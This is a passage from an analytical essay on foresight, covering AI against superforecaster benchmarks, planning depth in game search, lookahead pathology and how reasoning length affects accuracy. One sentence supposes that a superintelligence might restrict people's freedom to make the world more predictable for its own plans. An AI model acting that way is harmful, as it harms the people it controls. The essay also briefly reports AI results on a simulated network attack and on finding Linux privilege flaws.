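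Tetlock's earlier research had been much more discouraging. After fifteen years, it had shown that highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. In a 2009 article that Sotala quotes, Klein and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded that such forecasting is impossible because "large-scale historical developments are too complex to be forecast". They asked what would have happened if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could have known how.

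The experts' failure to beat newspaper readers is weak evidence that the task is impossible, since it might be possible to do better than both groups. Experts learn from quick, clear feedback, which weather forecasters get every day. Intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right, and the psychologist James Shanteau lists them among the professions whose experts perform badly. The three eggs are a better argument because, as with the weather, a difference too small for anyone to observe grows until its effects are large, in this case changing a whole century. But this rules out only forecasts that depend on such details. Someone in 1900 couldn't have predicted Hitler, but could reasonably have predicted that more people would live in cities.

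The two bodies of research also cover different time spans. The Good Judgment Project mostly asked about the following weeks and months, while Kahneman and Klein wrote about the long term. There is less evidence about the years in between. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, but this comparison doesn't show whether both groups forecast well or badly.

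### AI systems against the best human forecasters

If AI systems became clearly better than superforecasters with the same information, that would show that even the best human forecasters are some way from the limit of what can be predicted from it. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two in a benchmark called ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about how a regularly published figure, such as a share price or an economic statistic, will change. Market questions come from prediction platforms and are about events, for example whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

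In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Superforecasters were still ahead. ForecastBench uses a version of the score that runs from 0 to 1, so its figures look better than those of the Good Judgment Project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 points, about a year of AI progress, and predicted that AI would match them in November 2026.

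In July 2026, sooner than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement about one-off events.

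However, the comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest systems. The institute therefore has to adjust the scores for the difficulty of the questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but teams did consistently beat individuals in the original project.

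Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems are copying the market. The models had access to the current market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with it at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, checked the forecasters that had enough resolved market questions and found that 442 did worse than the price and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. These results weaken the evidence that AI has good judgement of its own, but the superforecasters didn't reliably beat the price either.

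The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more direct test, because its AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same new questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. In early 2026 both groups answered 99 questions, and Metaculus scored them head to head, with zero meaning a tie. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. A team of the ten best AI systems lost to ten professionals by 1.25 points a question, compared with 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The AI team did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on the others, though there were few questions of some types.

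The latest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), put the professionals ahead by only 0.26 points, far too little to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system. Adding more AI systems didn't help. A team of all 274 lost by 12.08 points because the weaker systems made the combined forecast less accurate.

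Some observers think AI has already gone further. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster De Neufville (2026) wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and he had changed his mind. He works with one of the companies that build these systems. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, though the Metaculus results support "equal" better than "beat".

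All of these contests test forecasts about the near future. The Metaculus questions of early 2026 all had answers by May, and a system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after its developers submit it. The results show that AI systems are about as accurate as the best humans at predicting events weeks or months ahead. It isn't yet clear whether AI can predict further ahead than humans, because too few of its forecasts about events years away can be checked so far.

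### Forecasting what would happen if

The minister also wants to know what inflation will be in a year if she floats the currency, and what it will be if she doesn't. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at this in November 2026.

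An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead the minister. Suppose governments usually float their currencies when they are already in serious trouble. High inflation will then often follow a float, even if floating does nothing to cause it. She needs to compare what would happen with and without the float in the same circumstances. Alexander suggests that an AI system could forecast every combination of the relevant variables and compare cases that differ only in the one she controls. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. Nobody has shown that this works, and it relies on including all the variables that matter.

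Researchers can't check the probabilities in long-range forecasts against the real world, because history happens only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses simulated worlds that can be replayed many times. One is FreeCiv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations grow, trade and fight. The researchers played eight games to turn 60, then replayed each from that point 1,000 times with different random events. If a city fell in 300 of a game's replays, the best possible forecast was about 30%, and the researchers could measure how far each AI model's forecast was from that.

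In one FreeCiv test, models received a fact about the future, such as one that made a later event more likely, and then made a new forecast. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But the size of the change was often wrong, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. Good foresight evidently requires knowing how much one thing affects another, as well as in which direction.

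The models did better at predicting new infections after a vaccination campaign in a simulated epidemic. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models were generally more accurate.

### How close people are to the limit

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence thinks unpredictability limits how intelligent anything can be, since good decisions depend on predictions. In a 2016 passage that Sotala quotes, Lawrence writes that beyond some distance "things become too misty to compute any more", because errors accumulate and removing them takes exponentially more computing.

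A short prediction horizon would also make it less likely that AI will transform the world quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's (2025) view that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology". On this view, even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and they might come slowly enough for societies to adapt. A short horizon is consistent with this view, because very capable systems that could predict hardly any further ahead than a good human forecaster would have less of an advantage in business or politics.

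Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that humans may not be close to them. The Good Judgment Project is good evidence that most people aren't, since the superforecasters made much better predictions from the same news. It is weaker evidence about the superforecasters themselves, who might already have been close to the limits.

The exponential need for computing is also less of an obstacle because the supply is growing exponentially. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing available for AI, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each extra week of foresight needed ten times as much computing, forecasts would reach a week further each year for as long as that trend lasted. But more computing can't replace measurements that nobody made, so Lawrence's argument is strongest where the initial error is the main problem.

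The AI results of 2026 are consistent with both views. AI systems improved quickly and then matched the best humans, which we would expect if AI and humans were approaching the same limit, but also if AI were on its way to overtaking humans. The gap at Metaculus hardly changed between spring and summer, though a single season is too short to show whether AI has reached a plateau or only paused. If AI forecasters clearly outperform the best humans over the next few years, Sotala will have been right about superforecasters as well as about ordinary people.

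The simulated worlds measure more directly how far AI is from the limit. On FreeCiv questions whose true probability was between 5% and 95%, none of the 24 models did better than a simple guess based on how often similar events happened in other games. The best model's error was 0.103, while the simple guess had an error of 0.074. The models hadn't seen the other games, so they did worse partly because they had less information. But in the epidemic without vaccination, the researchers made a forecast from standard textbook equations, using only what they had told the models. Only 7 of the 24 models beat that forecast, so the other 17 could have done better with the information they had.

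Lee and colleagues ran most of the models on their lowest reasoning settings, so the results probably understate what the models can do. The models also received only a written summary of each world, while the replays started from its complete state, so even a perfect reasoner might not have reached the ideal score. As with weather forecasts, predictions became less accurate the further ahead they looked. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), the average error on numerical questions was nearly five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead.

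On numerical questions, the models' upper estimates were consistently too low. The models gave a value that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time, but at 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded it 55.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same mistake in forecasts from historical data on measles in the United States, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the value 82.3% of the time.

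Unpredictability can't excuse errors that keep going in the same direction, because the forecaster could reduce them without any new data. A forecaster who doesn't know how large an outbreak will be can give a wider range, and over many outbreaks, about a quarter should then exceed the forecaster's 75th-percentile estimate.

The best human forecasters may have a similar weakness. According to Alexander, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one before the year ended. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and a single trend that surprised everyone could explain many of these mistakes. But if the pattern is real, even superforecasters could get better at predicting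 at least one important subject.

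## Planning more steps ahead

Even with an excellent inflation forecast, the finance minister would still have to plan whether to close the banks before or after she announces the float. Planning is the other part of foresight. *Planning depth* is the number of future steps a planner examines before acting, counting both the planner's own choices and other people's responses. Much of what researchers know about it comes from board games, where the rules fix what each move does and only the players' choices are uncertain.

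### The arithmetic of looking ahead

A *game tree* represents every way a game could continue from a given position. It has a branch for each move the player could make, then a branch for each reply to each of those moves, and so on to the end of the game. To choose a move, a program scores the last positions its search reaches and works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move. Computer scientists call this method *minimax*.

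The tree grows very quickly. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from, so there are 35 positions one move ahead, 1,225 two moves ahead (one by each player), about 1.5 million four moves ahead and more than two trillion eight moves ahead. A program that can examine N positions can therefore look d moves ahead, where

d ≈ log(N)/log(35)

Ten times more computing adds only about 0.65 moves.

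A program can do better by *pruning*, which means skipping branches that can't affect its choice. Suppose it has found one move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a queen. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program doesn't need to check the opponent's other 34 replies. If it always examines the best moves first, it can reach the same decision by looking at only about the square root of the full number of positions. With ten times more computing, it can then look about 1.3 moves further ahead. This is an ideal, because a program that always knew which moves were best wouldn't need to search.

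Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing grows tenfold each year. Ten more years at that rate would provide ten billion times as much computing, but would let a chess player search only about 6.5 moves further by brute force, or 13 with ideal pruning. Few people would call a chess player superintelligent for seeing 13 moves further.

### Judging positions and choosing lines

No computer can search chess to the end, so a program has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) proposed making this estimate with an *evaluation function*, a formula that gives a position a rough score, for example by counting each side's remaining pieces. He also distinguished Type A programs, which examine every line to the same depth, from Type B programs, which follow only plausible lines and stop only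 where the position is stable enough to judge. A program that stops just after capturing a queen may miss that it is about to lose its own. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy* page, Shannon wanted to keep the machine from wasting time on "totally pointless variations".

Searching selectively adds far more depth than faster hardware does. A player who considers only three moves each turn can look almost 13 moves ahead with the 1.5 million positions that an exhaustive search needs to look four moves ahead. But those three moves have to include the right one. If they include it 95% of the time, the chance that they include it on all 13 turns is only about half.

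Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022) quotes an example from Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook played checkers against the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Chinook was searching 20 moves deep and calculated that it had an advantage. Several moves later its estimate fell to even, then to a disadvantage, and eventually Schaeffer's team resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that at move 11, one move after Chinook's mistake, he knew he would win. Chinook would have had to search 60 moves deep to see that its tenth move lost. Even with only four choices per turn and ideal pruning, those 40 extra moves would take about a trillion times more computing.

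The only evidence of what Tinsley saw is his own account, and he can't have examined every line for 60 moves. Schaeffer attributes this foresight to experience, since Tinsley had studied the game intensely. Chinook would have seemed to have more foresight, going by the number of positions each examined. Depth is therefore a poor measure of foresight unless we also know how well a player judges positions and which lines they leave out.

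### How far ahead people plan

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead (Gobet and Waters, 2023, *Searching for answers*). *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured how far players look ahead in a simple game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible positions, which leaves plenty of room to plan.

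The researchers couldn't observe planning depth directly, so they estimated it with a program that scores positions by their features, searches the most promising lines of play first, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as a distracted person would. They adjusted the program to match each person's choices and took the length of the best line it found as that person's planning depth. The program correctly predicted 41% of the moves it hadn't been adjusted to, on a board with up to 36 empty squares. People who knew the game could tell its play from human play only 55% of the time.

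Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total, although they played faster. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a phone app.

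Experienced players were also better at remembering the features that matter in the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues think this lets players judge more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. If so, pattern recognition helps make deep planning possible, and both sides of the old debate are partly right.

In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they planned more deeply but didn't play better. According to the fitted program, they also overlooked more features, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

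The estimate that people plan four to six moves ahead is probably too high. The program often keeps searching when nothing it finds will change its choice, whereas people tend to stop, and van Opheusden and colleagues got lower figures when they allowed for this. The later moves in a person's plan are also likely to be vague. The finding that depth increases with practice is more reliable than the estimates of depth, but five sessions don't bring anyone to Tinsley's level, so the study can't show how much of a champion's strength comes from depth.

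### When looking further makes choices worse

In chess and checkers, programs that search deeper usually play better. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that in infinitely many other games, searching deeper brings a program's choices closer to random, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

Suppose a player has to choose between a winning move and a losing one, and judges any position correctly 80% of the time. If the player judges the two resulting positions directly, and tosses a coin when they look the same, the choice will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose the player looks one step further, at ten possible replies to each move. After the winning move, the player is still winning whatever the opponent does, but the move will look winning only if the player judges all ten replies correctly, which has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). After the losing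 move, one of the ten replies wins for the opponent. That move will look winning only if the player misjudges that reply and judges the other nine correctly, which has a 3% chance. Usually both moves look losing and the player tosses a coin, so the choice is right only 54% of the time.

Minimax goes wrong here because it treats every estimate as certain, so one wrong estimate among the ten replies is enough to make it reject a good move.

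In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found the same effect in a game that Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. The players start with a board of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left, which decides the winner. An obvious way to judge a position is to count the ones. With 15 moves to go and a choice between a winning and a losing move, a player who uses this count and looks one move ahead chooses correctly 58.8% of the time. Looking ten moves ahead reduces this to 53.8%, and looking 13 moves ahead reduces it to 50.1%, about the same as guessing. A player who looks 14 moves ahead can work out the result and always chooses correctly.

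The problem occurs even though counting the ones becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. It arises because the squares are independent of each other, so knowing how good one position is doesn't help in judging the positions next to it. Nau then filled the board differently, so that positions reached by similar moves had similar prospects. With 14 moves to go, looking one move ahead gave the right choice 87.7% of the time, and looking ten moves ahead gave it 97.3%. Chess is probably more like this second game, since a player who is a queen ahead will usually still be winning a few moves later.

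According to later research summarised in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024), deeper search is most harmful when there are many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions have little in common, and when the evaluation has only a few possible values, such as "winning" and "losing". *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found the effect outside artificial games too, in some positions in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah, and in a sliding-tile puzzle.

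Economic policy may sometimes meet these conditions too. The minister's four measures, for example, worked only as a complete package. If changing one step of a plan can change the result so much, rough judgements aren't a good basis for comparing long plans.

The players in Nau's games know the rules perfectly and only misjudge positions. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) instead studied planners whose weakness is that they learned the effects of their actions from limited experience.

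Suppose a company can take a safe $5 million now or start a project that pays $15 million if four stages in a row succeed. Each stage has a 70% chance of success, so the project is worth 0.7⁴ × 15, or $3.6 million on average. But the company has seen each kind of stage only ten times, and by luck eight of the ten attempts at each succeeded. It therefore values the project at 0.8⁴ × 15, or $6.1 million, and wrongly chooses it. A manager who looked only at the first stage would have taken the $5 million and done better.

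Luck could also have made the project look worse than it was, but a company with dozens of possible projects will choose the one that looks best, which it has probably overestimated. Long plans make this worse because there are more of them to choose from and the errors multiply at each stage. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, drawing too detailed a conclusion from too little data.

The number of policies a planner could choose grows quickly as its horizon gets longer. In a world with ten situations and two possible actions in each, there are 1,024 complete policies. If the planner knows the rewards and there are no ties, it will always choose the same policy when it considers only immediate rewards, whatever it believes about the consequences of its actions. With a long enough horizon, it could choose any of at least 256, depending on those beliefs.

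Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of this size. They scored each plan on its rewards over roughly the next 100 steps, but with so little data the planners did best on average when they looked fewer than three steps ahead. The best horizon grew with more data. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger problem where the planner knew the rules but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures.

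A short horizon helps only if the planner's model of the world is inaccurate. If the project really did pay $30 million, it would be worth $7.2 million, and the manager who looked only one stage ahead would lose by refusing it. Planners can also test how far to trust their model. Jiang and colleagues had their planners set aside some of the data and choose the horizon whose plans did best on it, and this came close to the best fixed horizon for every amount of data. A superintelligence could presumably do the same, so being able to look further ahead need not harm it. But looking further ahead would help little until its judgement and knowledge of the world were good enough.

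### Managing with a shorter forecast

Planners can also reduce how much foresight they need. If the minister signs a credit agreement with another country now, she can borrow later without having predicted when she would need to. She can also prepare a response to each problem instead of a plan for each possible future. Six problems that may or may not occur make 64 possible futures, but she needs only six responses if each problem can be handled separately.

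Correcting course is the most familiar method. A hiker whose compass is off by five degrees will be about 870 metres off course after ten kilometres. If the hiker corrects course at a landmark every 500 metres, the error never exceeds about 45 metres, and the hiker doesn't have to predict it. The minister can likewise review interest rates every month instead of fixing them for a year.

She can also make other people's behaviour easier to predict. If the government credibly guarantees bank deposits, depositors have much less reason to queue outside the banks on Monday, and she no longer has to work out what they will do if they panic. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (Van Dijk and Polani, 2011) studies a related idea, in which an agent chooses actions that reduce how much information it has to process later.

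Ribbonfarm's *How Many Steps Do You Really Look Ahead?* (2013) suggests that people rely on such methods nearly all the time. It estimates that people look only one step ahead in most varied everyday tasks, with the order of things around them prompting the next action. The estimate isn't based on measurements, but it is plausible for tasks such as making breakfast.

Some of these methods are forms of foresight, while others replace it. To arrange a credit line, the minister has to think of the danger while other countries are still willing to lend, though she only has to foresee what could happen, not predict what will. Correcting course is closer to a substitute for foresight, because the hiker only has to notice errors after they occur. But it works only if mistakes show up quickly and can be undone. The minister may not learn for a year whether floating the currency was a good idea, and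 by then she can't go back to the old rate.

A system's foresight may also come from its designers. Rovatsos points out in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence* that some of the anticipation in an AI system takes place when designers build it and some while it runs. For example, a thermostat can't predict winter, but it keeps a house warm because an engineer planned for cold weather when designing it.

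These methods weaken the argument that a short prediction horizon would limit what a superintelligence could do, because errors that grow too fast to predict may still be easy to correct. Humans already use the same methods, though, so a superintelligence would gain an advantage only by using them better, for example by noticing mistakes sooner. If it had enough power, it could also make the world more predictable by restricting what people can do, which could help its plans while harming those people.

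### Long tasks and deep plans in AI models

The AI systems of 2026 can carry out very long tasks. Besides the translation of Bun, Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let users gain privileges they shouldn't have. Work on this scale would have seemed beyond language models a few years ago.

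But a long task doesn't have to involve a deep plan. A thousand flaws are largely separate problems, and the work on Bun could be divided up too. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If tests catch nine out of ten mistakes and the system repairs them, the chance of finishing with no mistakes left rises to 90%, even though the system looks no further ahead.

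The rapid progress on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of planning, since a player who has worked out the rules still has to use them to reach a goal. But players also learn from each move, so the scores reflect exploration and correction as well as planning. A cleaner test of planning would give a model the full rules, require the whole plan before the first move, and increase the number of steps until the model failed. Researchers could then compare the result with the model's score when it is allowed to correct itself.

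Planning also requires comparing the effects of different actions. In Lee and colleagues' simulated worlds, the models often misjudged how much one thing affects another, though most were on their lowest reasoning settings. A planner that makes this mistake may choose a difficult action that helps little over an easier one that would help much more.

### Whether superintelligence needs an internal simulation

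In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) argue that superintelligence requires a more basic ability that language models lack, which is to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds. They say a system must run possible futures forward, compress its experience into lasting general concepts, and choose actions that test and improve its simulation. Without simulated futures, they think, memory is only a database, and without the ability to choose such actions, the system can answer questions but not act for itself.

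Their most useful distinction is between predicting what will come next and what will happen if the system intervenes. The first is the probability of the next state of the world given the present one. The second also depends on an action, which they write as do(a). A planner that confuses the two will choose badly however many steps it examines. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. The minister faces the same problem when she looks at what happened after other countries floated their currencies.

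This is a good argument that planners need some way to work out what their actions would cause, but a weaker one that they need an *internal simulation*. A central bank runs its simulations on a computer, and an AI system could likewise write a program to simulate an economy. Tinsley may have recognised a winning position without playing out the game in his mind. Yuan and Chua could answer that deciding what goes into the program still takes an understanding of how the economy works. That is plausible, but it broadens the claim to include almost any kind of understanding.

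They propose three tests but report no results. The first is to predict where a dropped apple will go. The second is to recognise that a person who didn't see an object move may look for it in the old place. The third, which is very close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures, is to play a new game without a manual, infer its rules and revise them after mistakes. If the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 count as passing, either the best language models already simulate possible worlds to some extent, or a system can pass the test without doing so. To tell which, researchers would have to look inside the models for a representation of the game, alter it, and see whether the models' plans change to match.

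## Deliberating for longer

Working out a forecast or a plan takes a series of steps, and a hard question can take thousands. The *length* of a deliberation is the number of steps that build on or correct earlier ones, regardless of how much time they take. If the finance minister takes 200 such steps in three weeks and a faster mind takes the same 200 in one night, their deliberations are equally long.

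A slow mind with enough time could therefore deliberate for as long as an accelerated one. Speed determines how much thinking a mind can do before a deadline. Without a deadline, deliberation is limited by whatever breaks the chain of steps before it reaches an answer.

The count is rough, because anyone can describe one large step as two small ones, but it is good enough for comparing two attempts at the same problem. It also leaves out work that could be done in parallel. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which the nonprofit METR reports how long a task AI systems can complete, makes the same distinction. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone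 who knows what has already been tried.

### What stops people

People get tired, which limits how long they can deliberate. Someone who can concentrate for four hours a day, 250 days a year, can do about 40,000 hours of hard thinking in a 40-year career, and few people spend a whole career on one question. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. He then needed another year, and help from his former student Richard Taylor, to repair an error in it.

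People also forget. Notes preserve results better than reasons, so a mathematician who returns to a calculation after six months may find the formula she chose but not her reasons for rejecting the others.

Death ends every individual's thinking, but science continues because people pass their work on. Astronomers have reasoned about the motion of the planets in this way for more than two thousand years. Some information gets lost at each handover, though, and in hospitals this can lead to medical errors. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports that errors fell by 23% at nine hospitals after doctors learned a standard way to pass on information about their patients when shifts changed. Other changes during the study may have contributed, but poor handovers had probably been causing a good share of the errors.

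An AI system doesn't tire, and its developers can copy its state exactly, so it avoids some of these losses. It can still forget, because a long task eventually fills its context window and some material has to be removed. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an ARC test in which the official setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its older actions too. Keeping the reasoning, and condensing old material instead of deleting it, raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote a sixth as much, presumably because it no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

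### The arithmetic of long reasoning

Suppose a problem takes *n* steps, each of which is right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then pⁿ. For a hundred steps, that is 37% if each step is 99% reliable and 90% if each is 99.9% reliable.

If a thinker has a small error rate *e* per step, its chance of success falls to a half after about 0.69/*e* steps. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%, so a thinker that makes a tenth as many mistakes can reason ten times as far. In weather forecasting, by contrast, measuring ten times as accurately extends the forecast by only a fixed number of days.

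It also means that two minds can perform similarly on short problems and very differently on long ones. With error rates of 1% and 0.1% per step, they will solve a ten-step problem 90% and 99% of the time, respectively. On a 500-step problem, the first will succeed less than 1% of the time and the second 61%. A superintelligence only slightly more careful than a good human reasoner at each step could solve long problems that the human would almost never solve.

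BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks* describes a simulated attack on a company's network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, that has 32 steps and would take human professionals about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard, the model got each one right about 96% of the time. To complete the attack nine times in ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time, which means making about one-eleventh as many mistakes. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have produced this result.

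Real failures are also less random than the formula implies. When METR tested an agent based on GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small risk of a slip, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. The agent must often have lacked something the task required, which more care wouldn't have supplied.

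Another way to use more thinking is to make many independent attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of sixty will succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But this helps only if somebody can recognise the success. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Sixty attempts will produce about three right answers and 57 wrong ones, and nearly six of the wrong ones will pass. An answer picked at random from those that passed will be right only about a third of the time. Taking the most common answer will usually give a wrong one if 5% of the attempts are right and 10% make the same mistake.

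Checking helps most when it happens early. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. A complete attempt will succeed only 0.6% of the time, so someone who can check only the final answer will need about 169 attempts on average, or nearly 17,000 steps. Someone who can check each step and repeat it when it fails will need about 105 steps on average.

### How a language model thinks for longer

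*Test-time computing* is the computing a model does on a particular problem after its training is finished. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a language model, which then stay fixed. When someone asks a question, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering therefore does at least a hundred times as much computing as one that writes 100.

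The extra tokens help because they store intermediate results. A model that answers 17 × 24 immediately has to do the whole multiplication while producing its first few tokens. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add them to get 408, and it can check the result by dividing by 24. Each token comes from a fixed number of layers of calculation, which limits how many operations a model can do in sequence unless it writes out its reasoning before answering.

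Developers train *reasoning models* to use this extra writing well. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers. Models learn to recheck a result or try another approach, without anyone showing them when to do so. The user can allow more or less thinking for each question, or run several attempts in parallel and choose among the answers.

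### Exchanging training for thinking

Before reasoning models existed, Andy Jones (2021) measured how training and thinking can replace each other in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. The programs played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. They trained by playing against themselves on boards of up to nine by nine, and their thinking consisted of searching through possible moves. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much search, until there was no search left to cut.

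The exchange works in the other direction too, and whether more training or more thinking is cheaper depends on how often the system will be used. Suppose training a program costs $1 million and thinking costs $1 a game. A program with a tenth of the training saves $900,000 but needs $15 of thinking a game to play as well, so it is cheaper overall for fewer than about 64,000 games. By the same reasoning, thinking longer makes most sense for a rare and difficult question, and more training makes most sense for a system that answers millions of ordinary ones.

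Hex is unusually well suited to thinking because the program has the full rules, so it can compute exactly what each move does, and every game ends with a clear winner. Jones's exchange rate of 10 to 15 probably doesn't apply to language models, but developers have since made the same kind of exchange with them.

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and each doubling of the model's thinking raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by roughly the same amount. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got a similar effect with a simple method. They trained a model on only 1,000 examples of reasoning, and when it tried to finish, their program added the word "Wait". The model often went back and corrected itself. Its score on a 30-problem competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. The benefit levelled off after about six interruptions, and beyond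 some point the model could start repeating itself instead of reasoning.

If each tenfold increase in thinking adds the same amount to a score, long deliberation soon becomes expensive. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the same money would buy ten times as much thinking after about 20 months, and work that costs $100,000 today would cost about $100 in five years.

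Models may also differ in how much they gain from thinking longer. METR's researchers proposed this in December 2026, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They were trying to explain why OpenAI's models had departed from their earlier trend in text prediction but not in two broad measures of ability. If this hypothesis is right, using extra steps well is a separate ability from predicting text well.

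### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were trivial counting questions with an irrelevant detail. In one, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% chance that they are of particular varieties, and is asked how many fruits there are. Claude models that reasoned for longer were more likely to try to use the probability and get the answer wrong.

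OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply the puzzle's complicated solution even if the question was simple. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, but when some models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors. Showing the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

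Revising answers can make a model less accurate. Suppose each round of revision corrects 20% of wrong answers but spoils 10% of right ones. A model that starts at 80% accuracy will fall to 76% after one round, 73% after two, and eventually 67%. The same revisions would help a model that started at 50%. So whether more thinking helps depends on how accurate the first answers are and how well the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

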